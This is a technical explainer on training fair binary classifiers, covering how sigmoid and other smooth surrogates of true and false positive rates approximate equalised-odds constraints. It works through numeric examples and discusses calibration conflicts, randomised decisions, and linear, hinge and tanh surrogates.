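# Soft true and false positive rates in fairness training: how sigmoid surrogates of equalised odds behave

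## Group error rates and why they cannot be trained on directly

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. A lender, for example, may use one to approve or reject loan applications. Such a classifier can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting people who would have repaid and approving people who go on to default. The rates of these mistakes often differ between demographic groups. Equalised odds is a fairness criterion that requires each kind of mistake to occur at the same rate in every group.

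The standard training method cannot train a classifier to meet this criterion directly, because it needs quantities that vary smoothly, and error rates come from counting yes-or-no decisions. The usual remedy is to replace each decision with a smooth function of the classifier's score and equalise the resulting "soft" rates. Equal soft rates do not always mean equal error rates, so how well this works depends on how closely the soft rates match the error rates.

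### Scores, thresholds and decisions

Most classifiers first compute a real number, the logit, and then use it to decide yes or no. The logit is written z = f_θ(x), where x is the person's features and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) turns the logit into a predicted probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12.

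The decision is positive when z is above 0, or equivalently when the predicted probability is above a threshold of 0.5. The chapter *Classification* of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* explains that 0.5 is the right threshold for a decision maker who knows the true probabilities and wants as few wrong decisions as possible. If wrongly accepting someone is worse than wrongly rejecting someone, the threshold should be higher. Changing the threshold is equivalent to subtracting a constant from every logit, so the rule "positive when z is above 0" can represent any threshold.

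### Error rates by group

Each person i in the data has a true label y, which is 1 or 0 (repaid or defaulted, say), and belongs to a group s. With two groups, A and B, the data fall into four cells, one for each combination of group and label. If N_sy is the number of people in a cell, the rate of positive decisions there is

rate(s, y) = (1/N_sy) × Σ 1{z_i > 0}, summed over everyone in group s with label y.

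The indicator 1{z_i > 0} equals 1 when z_i > 0 and 0 otherwise. For y = 1, the formula gives the group's true positive rate (TPR), the share of its members with true label 1 who receive a positive decision. For y = 0, it gives the false positive rate (FPR), the share of its members with true label 0 who receive a positive decision. Rates computed from actual decisions are called hard rates, and the difference in a hard rate between two groups, such as TPR_A − TPR_B, is called a hard gap.

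Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds, which requires the decision to be statistically independent of the group given the true label. For yes-or-no decisions, this means TPR_A = TPR_B and FPR_A = FPR_B. They also proposed a weaker condition, equality of opportunity, which keeps only the TPR equation. In lending, it requires that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but places no requirement on people who will default. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, use "equality of opportunity" for either equation alone, since in law enforcement the treatment of innocent people, which FPR measures, may matter more. This broader usage is convenient because the mathematics is the same for both rates.

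When there are more than two groups, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues compare each group's rate with that of the whole population (*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, 2018). Comparing the groups in pairs is also possible, but in their experience constraints on larger sets of people work better, because small sets raise the risk of overfitting and degenerate solutions.

A classifier that is always right satisfies equalised odds, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group. A useless classifier that accepts everybody also satisfies it, so the criterion has to be combined with an accuracy goal. *Classification* sets out the main objection to equalised odds, which is that when the share of people with label 1 differs between groups, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, and equalising them makes predictions worse for somebody. The labels may also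 record past injustice, in which case equal error rates against those labels achieve little. These are reasons to think before adopting the criterion, but they don't settle how to train for it.

### What gradient descent needs

Training means searching for parameter values that make a loss small. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one person is −log σ(z) if the true label is 1 and −log(1−σ(z)) if it is 0, averaged over everyone. Gradient descent starts from some initial θ and computes the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

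θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss),

where η is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this many thousands of times, in practice estimating each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. Slopes are all it has to go on. Cross-entropy suits it well, because the slope of one person's loss with respect to that person's logit is σ(z) − y. For a person with label 1 and a predicted probability of 0.60 the slope is −0.40, so raising the logit lowers the loss, and the pull weakens gradually as the probability approaches 1.

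### A hard rate is a step function

Consider eight qualified people (true label 1), four in each group.

| Qualified people | Predicted probability | Logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, two people | 0.95 | 2.94 | positive |
| Group A, two people | 0.25 | −1.10 | negative |
| Group B, four people | 0.60 | 0.41 | positive |

The hard TPR is 2/4 = 0.5 in group A and 4/4 = 1.0 in group B, so the hard gap is −0.5. The classifier rejects half the qualified people in group A and none in group B, even though the average predicted probability is 0.60 in both groups.

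Now suppose that one training step raises every logit by 0.1, as a small change in the model's intercept would. The predicted probabilities of 0.95, 0.25 and 0.60 become roughly 0.955, 0.269 and 0.624. Average cross-entropy over the eight people falls from 0.615 to 0.576, so the loss has registered the change. The hard TPRs are still 0.5 and 1.0, because no logit has crossed 0. To see how far this insensitivity extends, add an arbitrary constant b to all eight logits:

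| Shift b | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Hard gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.94 or lower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above −2.94, up to −0.41 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| above −0.41, up to 1.10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| above 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Plotted against b, the hard gap is a staircase with three jumps. Within each row its slope is zero, and at the jumps it has no slope. An algorithm standing at b = 0 and consulting the slope would learn nothing about which way to move or how far off the next change lies. (In this table the gap closes only when the classifier accepts everyone or rejects everyone. A model with more parameters could raise the two low scores in group A alone, but the hard gap has zero slope in those parameters too.)

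The same reasoning holds for any model whose logits vary continuously with θ. If no logit is exactly 0, a small enough change in θ leaves every logit on its own side of 0, so every decision stays put and so does every rate. In terms of the chain rule, the gradient of a hard rate is

(1/N_sy) × Σ H′(z_i) × (gradient of z_i),

where H is the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin. Its derivative H′ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, and each term in the sum vanishes with it. Cotter and colleagues put the consequence plainly: the gradients are zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based method has no prospect of success. ("Almost everywhere" is a technical phrase, meaning that the exceptions occupy no volume in the space of parameters.) The difficulty is not peculiar to neural networks. *FairGBM* (2022), a method for gradient boosting, which builds a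 classifier out of many small decision trees, replaces the step function for the same reason.

More data does not fix the zero gradient. With 10,000 qualified people in a group, the TPR changes in steps of only 0.0001, but it is still flat between steps. Giving the fairness term more weight does not help either. If a developer adds λ times the hard gap to the loss, the extra gradient is λ × 0, so training proceeds as if there were no fairness term, however large λ is.

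### The constrained problem and its penalised form

Setting aside for a moment how to solve it, the problem that a developer wants to solve is this:

minimise the average prediction loss over θ, subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ ε and |FPR_A − FPR_B| ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, express the same requirement as a single limit on the larger of the two gaps. Equality of opportunity uses only one of the two constraints. Bendekgey and Sudderth give several reasons for not setting ε to zero: exact equality may be achievable only by trivial classifiers, it may greatly reduce accuracy, and equality on the training data does not guarantee equality on new data. In a very small dataset, a nonzero ε can still require exact equality. The TPRs in the running example move in steps of 0.25, so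 a tolerance of 0.1 allows no gap between them.

The penalised form moves the gaps into the quantity that training minimises:

minimise average prediction loss + λ × (|TPR_A − TPR_B| + |FPR_A − FPR_B|).

The added term is a fairness penalty, and its weight λ is the multiplier. Many variants exist, such as squaring the gaps or using a separate multiplier for each rate. Whichever form is used, gradient-based training has to replace the indicator 1{z > 0} with a smooth surrogate φ(z), which turns the hard gaps into soft ones. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls the hard gap minus the soft gap the surrogate-fairness gap. The paper studies demographic parity, which compares rates of positive decisions without regard to the true label, but the same definition applies to TPR and FPR.

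The penalised form is easier to program, but it is not always equivalent to the constrained form. Bendekgey and Sudderth state that for every tolerance on the soft gap there is a λ for which the constrained solution also minimises the penalised objective. This is true of convex problems under mild conditions, but not in general. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a one-variable counterexample in which cos(x) is minimised for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin(ε). No penalty weight c gives this solution, because the penalised objective, cos(x) + c·sin(x), is concave and its minimum is therefore always at an end of the interval. When c is below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and when c is above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos(x) larger than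 necessary. At c = 1 the two ends tie.

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the same failure can occur in fairness training. A weaker result by Bendekgey and Sudderth still holds. Any local minimum of the penalised problem is also a local minimum of the constrained problem whose tolerance equals the soft gap reached in training. Someone who fixes λ therefore gets some tolerance but cannot choose it in advance.

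This makes λ awkward to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier under the requirement that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70%. None of the fixed coefficients they tried came within a percentage point of that level. They had more success when they adjusted the multiplier during training. For a gap constraint, the adjustment after each step would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ × (|gap| − ε)),

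where η_λ is a step size for the multiplier. The weight grows while the gap exceeds the tolerance and shrinks once the gap is comfortably inside it. This update needs only the value of the gap and not its slope, so a hard gap will serve, a fact that some training methods exploit. It is not a cure for non-convexity, however. Cotter and colleagues point out that such a process may oscillate between solutions and never settle, and in the cosine example Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version of the update to reach arcsin(ε).

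### Adjusting thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by choosing a separate threshold for each group after training, which requires no gradient with respect to θ. In the running example, lowering group A's threshold to 0.2 while keeping group B's at 0.5 brings both TPRs to 1.0. It also admits any unqualified member of group A whose predicted probability lies between 0.2 and 0.5, so the FPRs may diverge. Matching both rates at once usually requires some randomness, with a weighted coin toss deciding cases whose scores fall between two thresholds. Cruz and Hardt found this approach hard to beat on tabular data.

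Using a separate threshold for each group usually requires the decision maker to know each person's group at the moment of decision. That information may be missing. Two people with identical features may also receive different decisions because they belong to different groups, which Bendekgey and Sudderth note can be illegal in some domains. The developers of Fairlearn, an open-source library that implements the method, caution that separate thresholds might count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law. Training with a fairness constraint or penalty uses group membership only during training, and the finished classifier can apply one threshold to everyone.

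## What a soft rate measures

The simplest smooth surrogate is a number that the classifier already produces, the predicted probability p = σ(z). Putting p_i where the hard rate has the indicator 1{z_i > 0} gives the soft rate of a cell:

soft rate(s, y) = (1/N_sy) × Σ σ(z_i), summed over everyone in group s with label y.

For y = 1 this is the soft TPR, and for y = 0 it is the soft FPR. Each is the mean predicted probability in its cell, so a person with a predicted probability of 0.60 counts as 0.60 of a positive decision instead of a whole one. The soft gap is the difference in a soft rate between two groups. In the running example, the predicted probabilities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.25 and 0.25 in group A and 0.60 for everyone in group B. Both soft TPRs are 0.60, so the soft gap is 0, although the hard gap is −0.5.

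A soft rate has a gradient that training can follow:

(1/N_sy) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i) × (gradient of z_i).

The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is the slope of the sigmoid, which is positive for every logit. Raising all eight logits by 0.1 leaves both hard TPRs unchanged but moves the soft TPRs to 0.612 and 0.624 and the soft gap to −0.012.

### The equalised-odds penalty

The absolute form of the penalty is

λ × (|soft TPR_A − soft TPR_B| + |soft FPR_A − soft FPR_B|),

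and the squared form is

λ × ((soft TPR_A − soft TPR_B)² + (soft FPR_A − soft FPR_B)²).

The gradient of a squared gap is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the groups converge, and a fixed λ usually leaves a small gap. The gradient of an absolute gap does not shrink with the gap, and the function has a kink at 0. A large enough λ can hold the gap at 0, though in practice the updates may jump back and forth across the kink.

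In both forms, the slope of the penalty with respect to a predicted probability is the same for everyone in a cell. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2024) plot gradients of this kind in *FAIRRET*, a framework of differentiable fairness penalties. They observe that the gradients push a whole group's scores up or down together and carry little information about which individuals' scores should change.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) used an early version of the penalty in *Predict Responsibly* to train a model that either decides a case or passes it to an outside decision maker, such as a judge. Their penalty treats each decision as a random draw that is positive with probability p, and averages the absolute gaps in the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Because the false negative rate is 1 − TPR, this average is half the absolute form above. They describe the penalty as similar to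 earlier ones by Kamishima and colleagues and by Bechavod and Ligett, so the idea of penalising a smooth measure of unfairness is older than their paper.

Later work often traces the substitution to *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), by Madras, Creager and colleagues. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022), by Wang, Wang and Liu, does so too, but its formula instead uses the classifier's raw score and divides each cell's total by the size of the whole dataset, not the size of the cell. The divisor matters when cells differ in size. Suppose 1,000 people include 600 qualified members of group A and 200 of group B, all with a predicted probability of 0.60. Both soft TPRs are 0.60, but dividing by 1,000 gives 0.36 and 0.12, and a penalty on that difference would reach 0 only if group B's average were three times group A's. In their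 experiment on census income data, Wang and colleagues resampled the data to balance groups and labels, which makes the results of the two divisors proportional. On unbalanced data, a developer needs the cell means.

### A classifier that accepts people at random

Suppose that a lender accepts each applicant by a random draw, with probability p_i of a positive decision. Let D_i be 1 if the draw accepts person i and 0 otherwise. The expected value of D_i is p_i, so the expected hard rate in a cell is

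E[(1/N_sy) × Σ D_i] = (1/N_sy) × Σ p_i = soft rate(s, y).

This equality is exact. For a classifier that makes its decisions in this way, the soft gap is the expected hard gap.

A single round of draws can still produce a sizeable gap. In the running example, the two groups have equal TPRs in about 32% of rounds, and the average absolute gap is about 0.23. The penalty is still 0 because it averages the gap before taking the absolute value, so rounds favouring group A cancel rounds favouring group B. The gap varies less in larger groups. With 10,000 qualified people in each group and the same mix of probabilities, its standard deviation would be about 0.006.

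### An average over all thresholds

The soft rate also has an exact meaning for classifiers that use no randomness in their decisions. If a threshold t comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given p is p itself. Written as an integral, ∫₀¹ 1{p > t} dt = p. Averaging both sides over the qualified members of a group gives

soft TPR = E[p | Y = 1] = ∫₀¹ TPR(t) dt,

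where TPR(t) is the hard TPR that the group would have if the threshold were t. The same argument with Y = 0 gives the soft FPR. In the running example the integral has four pieces:

| Threshold t | Width | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Hard gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

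Multiplying each TPR by the width of its row and summing gives 0.60 for both groups. The soft gap is the signed area between the two TPR curves, and here an area of −0.175 cancels one of +0.175. At a threshold of 0.7, a lender would favour group A by as much as it favours group B at the actual threshold of 0.5.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), a study of how the right performance measure depends on how the threshold is chosen, contains the same identity. It proves that under a uniformly random threshold the expected loss equals the mean absolute error, the average distance between the label and the predicted probability. (The paper labels the positive class 0, so its formulas look reversed.) This distance averages 1 − soft TPR for people with label 1 and the soft FPR for people with label 0. The paper offers the uniform threshold as a model of a user who knows nothing about the conditions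 in which the classifier will operate. A developer doing fairness training usually does know the threshold, but the soft rate gives a threshold of 0.05 the same weight as the one in use.

Some training methods deliberately use a random threshold. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino, 2025) describes losses built from the expected counts of true and false positives and negatives when the threshold follows a chosen probability distribution. With two classes, this amounts to replacing each decision with F(p), the probability that the threshold falls below p. A uniform distribution gives F(p) = p, which produces the ordinary soft rate. *Weighted Score-Oriented Losses for Temporally Localized Event Prediction* (2026) uses the same construction to forecast events in time. According to Marchetti and colleagues, the best threshold for the trained model tends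 to lie where the chosen distribution is concentrated. For fairness training, this suggests concentrating the distribution around 0.5, which has much the same effect as making the sigmoid steeper.

They also show that optimising a measure computed from the expected counts is equivalent to optimising the measure's expected value if the measure is linear in the counts, and approximately equivalent otherwise. With the cell sizes fixed, a signed gap is linear in the counts but its absolute value is not. In the running example, the average absolute gap over thresholds is 0.35, while the absolute value of the average signed gap is 0.

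### Average scores as a fairness criterion

Equal soft rates were a fairness criterion before they became a training penalty. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied tools that output a probability estimate for someone else to use, such as the risk score a judge reads before setting bail. Their "balance for the positive class" requires people with label 1 to have the same average score in both groups, which is equality of soft TPRs. Their "balance for the negative class" requires the same for label 0, which is equality of soft FPRs. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, call the soft FPR the generalised false positive rate and 1 − soft TPR the generalised false negative rate. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, these are the ordinary error rates.

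When the score itself is the product, the soft gap directly measures unequal treatment. Pleiss and colleagues give the example of a risk tool used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's average risk estimates, without applying a threshold, among defendants who did not go on to commit crimes. The estimates were higher on average for African-American defendants than for white ones.

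Equal soft rates conflict with calibration, however. A classifier is calibrated within a group if, among the members who receive a predicted probability of p, a share p have label 1. The group's mean predicted probability must then equal its base rate μ, the share of its members with label 1. Splitting that mean by label gives

μ × soft TPR + (1 − μ) × soft FPR = μ,

which rearranges to a relation that Pleiss and colleagues use throughout their paper:

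1 − soft TPR = ((1 − μ)/μ) × soft FPR.

If the soft FPR is 0.2, a group with a base rate of 0.5 must have a soft TPR of 0.8, and a group with a base rate of 0.25 must have one of 0.4. Groups with different base rates can share both soft rates only when the soft FPR is 0 and the soft TPR is 1, which means perfect prediction. This is the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also prove an approximate version. The derivation above assumes only that the average prediction in each group equals the group's base rate, which is a weaker condition than full calibration.

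Hard equalised odds at a single threshold does not have this conflict. In the constructed example below, each group has 100 members. Within each group, the classifier gives one score to everyone it accepts and another to everyone it rejects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, unqualified | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Accepted: qualified, unqualified | 40, 10 | 32, 12 |
| Predicted probability if accepted | 0.80 | 0.73 |
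| Predicted probability if rejected | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Hard TPR, hard FPR | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Soft TPR, soft FPR | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.26 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups (32 of the 44 people accepted in group B are qualified, or 73%) and the decisions satisfy equalised odds exactly, but the soft gaps are still about 0.07 and 0.06. A soft penalty would therefore push this classifier away from calibration, while cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities, would push it back. The conflict disappears if only one of the two soft rates has to match, as in equality of opportunity. Pleiss and colleagues show that calibration is compatible with one such constraint, though sometimes only with a large loss of accuracy.

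### Changing confidence without changing decisions

The opposite of the running example's mismatch can also occur. Suppose all four qualified people in group A have a predicted probability of 0.9 and all four in group B have 0.6. All eight are above the threshold, so both hard TPRs are 1.0 and the hard gap is 0, but the soft gap is 0.3.

Here the penalty is positive even though the decisions already satisfy equality of opportunity. Suppose the features carry too little information to raise group B's scores without raising those of its unqualified members. Training can still remove the penalty by lowering group A's scores from 0.9 to 0.6. All eight people keep their positive decisions, but the classifier's probabilities become less accurate. Average cross-entropy over the eight rises by about 0.20 and the absolute penalty falls by 0.3λ, so the total loss falls whenever λ is above about 0.68.

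The same mechanism can hide a real disparity. If the members of group B in the running example instead have a predicted probability of 0.70, the soft gap is −0.10 and the hard gap is −0.5. Lowering group B's scores to 0.60 removes the penalty, but the two rejected people in group A remain rejected. Gradient descent does not favour raising their scores from 0.25 past 0.5, which would change their decisions, over adjusting the confidence of people far from the threshold, because the soft gap measures both kinds of change in the same units.

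A model can also shrink the soft gap by becoming less confident about everyone. Dividing every logit by 10 preserves its sign, so no decision changes, but predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 move to about 0.555 and 0.510, and the soft gap falls from 0.3 to 0.045. Cross-entropy counteracts this by penalising low-confidence predictions for people whose labels are easy to predict, but a large λ can outweigh that penalty.

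Buyl and colleagues guard against a related problem by dividing each group's rate by the overall rate, so that scaling all the rates down by a common factor does not reduce the penalty. Shrinking the logits towards 0 still reduces it, because the soft rates all approach 0.5 and their ratios approach 1. In this example, group A's relative deviation from the overall soft TPR falls from 0.20 to about 0.04.

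### Matching whole distributions

Two groups can have the same mean score but very different score distributions, as groups A and B do in the running example. A stronger requirement is that the scores have the same distribution in both groups within each label. Within each label, both groups then have the same share of scores above any threshold, so the hard gap is 0 at every threshold.

Madras and colleagues (2018) give a bound for the approximate case. The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes. The sum of the absolute hard gaps in TPR and FPR is at most the statistical distance between the groups among people with label 1 plus the same distance among people with label 0. This holds for scores because the scores above the threshold form one of the sets over which the distance takes its maximum.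 In the running example the groups have no score in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative, even though the means are equal.

The adversarial method works on the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from a person's features before making a prediction. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the person's group from the representation and the true label. The first network is trained to keep the representation useful while making the group harder for the adversary to predict. If the adversary received only the yes-or-no decision and the label, a perfect adversary's objective would equal the sum of the hard gaps, and the method would amount to an ordinary penalty. Because the adversary receives the representation, it can detect differences that do not show up in the current decisions.

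They tested whether this helps with new prediction tasks, using insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients grouped by age above or below 70. They used each method to learn a representation for one task, then trained new classifiers on that representation, with no fairness term, to predict ten other medical conditions. The adversarial method had the smallest equalised-odds gap on seven of the ten. Representations trained with a conventional fairness penalty did about as well on average as those trained with none. On one condition, the gaps were 0.281 for the adversarial method, 0.381 for the conventional penalty and 0.370 for no fairness term. These results are evidence that fairness in one classifier's outputs need not carry over to another classifier. The experiment did not directly compare soft gaps with hard gaps on the original task.

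The guarantee also depends on a near-perfect adversary, and Madras and colleagues attribute some uneven results to the instability of adversarial training. Perfect matching rules out equal soft rates with unequal decisions, but it still penalises a gap between scores of 0.9 and 0.6 when both lead to the same decision. Because equal distributions have equal means, perfect matching also conflicts with calibration whenever the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

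### Deploying the randomised classifier

Changing the deployed rule to accept each person with probability p makes the soft rate match the rule. The soft gap is then the expected hard gap, so a better surrogate isn't needed.

Deciding by random draw lowers accuracy. If p is the true probability that a person has label 1, a threshold of 0.5 is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A random draw that accepts with probability p is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 the error rises from 10% to 18%, and at p = 0.6 from 40% to 48%. In the running example, the threshold accepts six of the eight qualified people, while the random rule accepts 4.8 on average. The random rule achieves equality in expectation partly by rejecting qualified members of group B whom the threshold would accept.

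The main ethical objection to randomised decisions is that people with the same features can be treated differently. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines this in the coin toss of Hardt and colleagues, which gives everyone between a group's two thresholds the same odds. In the paper's loan example, white applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of approval, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. The odds also depend on race, and some black applicants have a 97.2% chance that no white applicant can get.

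Much of this criticism concerns sudden jumps in the odds, and an ordinary threshold has the largest jump possible. It always accepts someone with a predicted probability of 0.501 and always rejects someone with 0.499, whereas the random rule gives them nearly equal chances. Small and colleagues propose replacing the fixed odds with continuous curves whose slope is limited, so that a small change in score changes the chance of acceptance only slightly. Accepting people with probability σ(z) also limits the slope, to at most 1/4. Two people whose logits differ by 0.1 therefore have chances that differ by at most 0.025, and the same curve applies to both groups.

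These replies give similar people similar chances, but not necessarily similar outcomes. Pleiss and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, which combines calibration with one equal error rate. The method randomly selects a share of the better-served group and replaces their individual scores with the group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this randomness, especially in health care and criminal justice. Drawing decisions from σ(z) is less arbitrary because the probabilities reflect each person's own features, but an applicant with a 95% chance of approval can still lose a loan through bad luck. A lender would also have to stop rejected applicants from reapplying until a draw approved them.

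Buyl and colleagues warn that a model trained on the assumption of random decisions may later be used with a fixed threshold. *Predict Responsibly* makes this switch in the choice to pass a case on, though not in the final decision. Madras and colleagues drew that choice at random during training, but at test time the model passed on every case whose probability of being passed on exceeded 0.5. When a developer makes the same switch for the decisions themselves, the soft gap no longer equals the expected hard gap, and the developer has to measure the hard gap separately.

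## Linear, hinge, log-sigmoid and sigmoid surrogates compared

The sigmoid is one of several functions researchers have used in place of the yes-or-no decision. Any function φ that never falls as the logit rises can replace the sigmoid in the soft rates and soft gaps. These functions differ most in how they treat people whose logits are far from 0. A sigmoid counts each person as at most one positive decision, while some alternatives can count one person as hundreds.

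### The formulas

The linear surrogate, φ(z) = z, averages the logits themselves. It goes back to *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), which used it to limit differences in acceptance rates under the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. For a linear model such as logistic regression, the average logit is a linear function of the parameters, so the constraint is convex and training has no poor local minima. Donini and colleagues applied it to equality of opportunity in 2018. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) places it in a general framework in which the developer chooses a loss function and requires its average to be similar across groups. There, the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, gives hard rates, and a linear loss gives average outputs.

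*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), a companion paper by the same group as *Fairness Constraints*, addresses error rates. It counts only misclassified people, each weighted by their distance from the decision boundary. A person with label 0 is misclassified when z is above 0, so the surrogate for FPR is max(0, z). For TPR it is min(0, z). The difference between two groups' averages of this one-sided linear surrogate is not convex, so the paper uses convex-concave programming, which finds a local optimum.

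Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, restored convexity by using a convex surrogate for the upper limit on the gap and a concave one for the lower limit. Their experiments used the hinge functions max(0, 1 + z), which is never below the step function, and min(1, z), which is never above it.

Bendekgey and Sudderth proposed the log-sigmoid, −log σ(−z) = log(1 + e^z), which smooths max(0, z), and the sigmoid σ(z). Madras, Pitassi and Zemel had already used predicted probabilities in their 2017 penalty. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) proposed tanh(c × max(0, z)), where c is a positive constant. This function is 0 for negative logits and rises towards 1 for positive ones.

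The table applies each function to the running example, in which group A has logits of 2.94, 2.94, −1.10 and −1.10 and everyone in group B has 0.41. Because all eight people have label 1, the one-sided linear and log-sigmoid functions appear in their TPR form.

| Surrogate | φ(z) | Slope far to the left | Slope far to the right | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decision | 1{z > 0} | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
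| Linear | z | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| One-sided linear | min(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + z) | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(z) | 1 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Sigmoid | σ(z) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Tanh, c = 1 | tanh(max(0, z)) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Tanh, c = 5 | tanh(5 × max(0, z)) | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |

The classifier rejects half of group A and no one in group B, yet the linear gap is positive because group A's two very confident acceptances outweigh its two narrow rejections. Penalising that gap would lower group A's scores relative to group B's. The one-sided linear surrogate happens to do well here because it counts only the rejections.

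The tanh surrogate with c = 5 is also close to the hard gap. Padh and colleagues prove that it converges to the step function as c grows, but warn that a large c makes the gradient behave worse. The function is also flat for all negative logits, so in this example the two rejected members of group A contribute no gradient. The penalty can shrink the gap by pulling group B's scores down towards rejection, but it cannot directly raise the scores of rejected people. Padh and colleagues report smaller losses of accuracy than earlier methods on four datasets, but they combined the surrogate with a new multi-objective training algorithm, so the results do not isolate the effect of tanh.

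### Covariance as a difference of mean logits

*Fairness Constraints* presents its constraint as a limit on a covariance, the covariance between a person's group and their signed distance from the decision boundary. For a linear model, the paper uses the logit as this distance. Let s_i be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, let q be the share of people in group A, and let m_A and m_B be the mean logits. The covariance is

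(1/N) × Σ (s_i − q) z_i.

Each member of group A contributes (1 − q)z_i to the sum and each member of group B contributes −q·z_i. The logits in group A add up to qN·m_A and those in group B to (1 − q)N·m_B. Substituting these totals gives

covariance = q(1 − q)m_A − q(1 − q)m_B = q(1 − q) × (m_A − m_B).

The covariance is therefore the linear soft gap multiplied by a constant that depends only on the group sizes. This constant affects how strict a given covariance limit is. With equal groups it is 0.25, so a limit of c allows a difference in mean logits of up to 4c. The Bank Marketing dataset, which records whether a bank's clients took up a deposit offer, has 39,210 people in one age group and 1,978 in the other, so the constant is about 0.046 and the same limit allows a difference of about 22c.

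Equal acceptance rates do not always make the covariance approximately zero, even in a large training set, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do. In the earlier example, the classifier accepts everyone, with predicted probabilities of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The mean logits are 2.20 and 0.41, so the covariance for equally sized groups is 0.45, regardless of the number of people. Zhang and colleagues construct one dataset in which a linear surrogate gap is 0 and the actual gap is 0.25, and another in which the actual gap is 0 and the surrogate gap is 0.5.

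### Conditioning on the true label

Much of the work on surrogates concerns demographic parity, which ignores the true label. Restricting every sum, count and average to people with label 1 gives the corresponding result for TPR, and restricting them to people with label 0 gives the result for FPR. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that their results for demographic parity often extend to equality of opportunity in this way.

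The restriction has to apply to the constant q as well as to the logits. According to Yao and colleagues, the original covariance constraint for error rates summed over the whole training set, which did not match the intended criterion, and its authors later corrected it. Suppose that 50% of group A and 60% of group B have label 0. A covariance that uses each group's share of the whole population is then zero when group A's soft FPR is 1.2 times group B's, because it compares each group's soft false positive total with the size of the whole group instead of the number of people in it who have label 0.

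### Satisfying the linear constraint without changing decisions

Lohaus and colleagues identify two weaknesses of the linear surrogate. The first is that it is unaffected by the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every logit. Adding b to every logit turns the soft gap into (m_A + b) − (m_B + b), which still equals m_A − m_B. In the running example, shifting the logits moved the hard gap between 0, 0.5 and −0.5, but the linear gap is 0.52 at every shift. Lohaus and colleagues demonstrate this on 600 synthetic points by sliding the boundary of a classifier trained with the linear constraint sideways. The constraint value stays the same while the difference in acceptance rates changes. The linear constraint therefore places no limit on the intercept, which often strongly affects how many members of each group fall on either side of the boundary.

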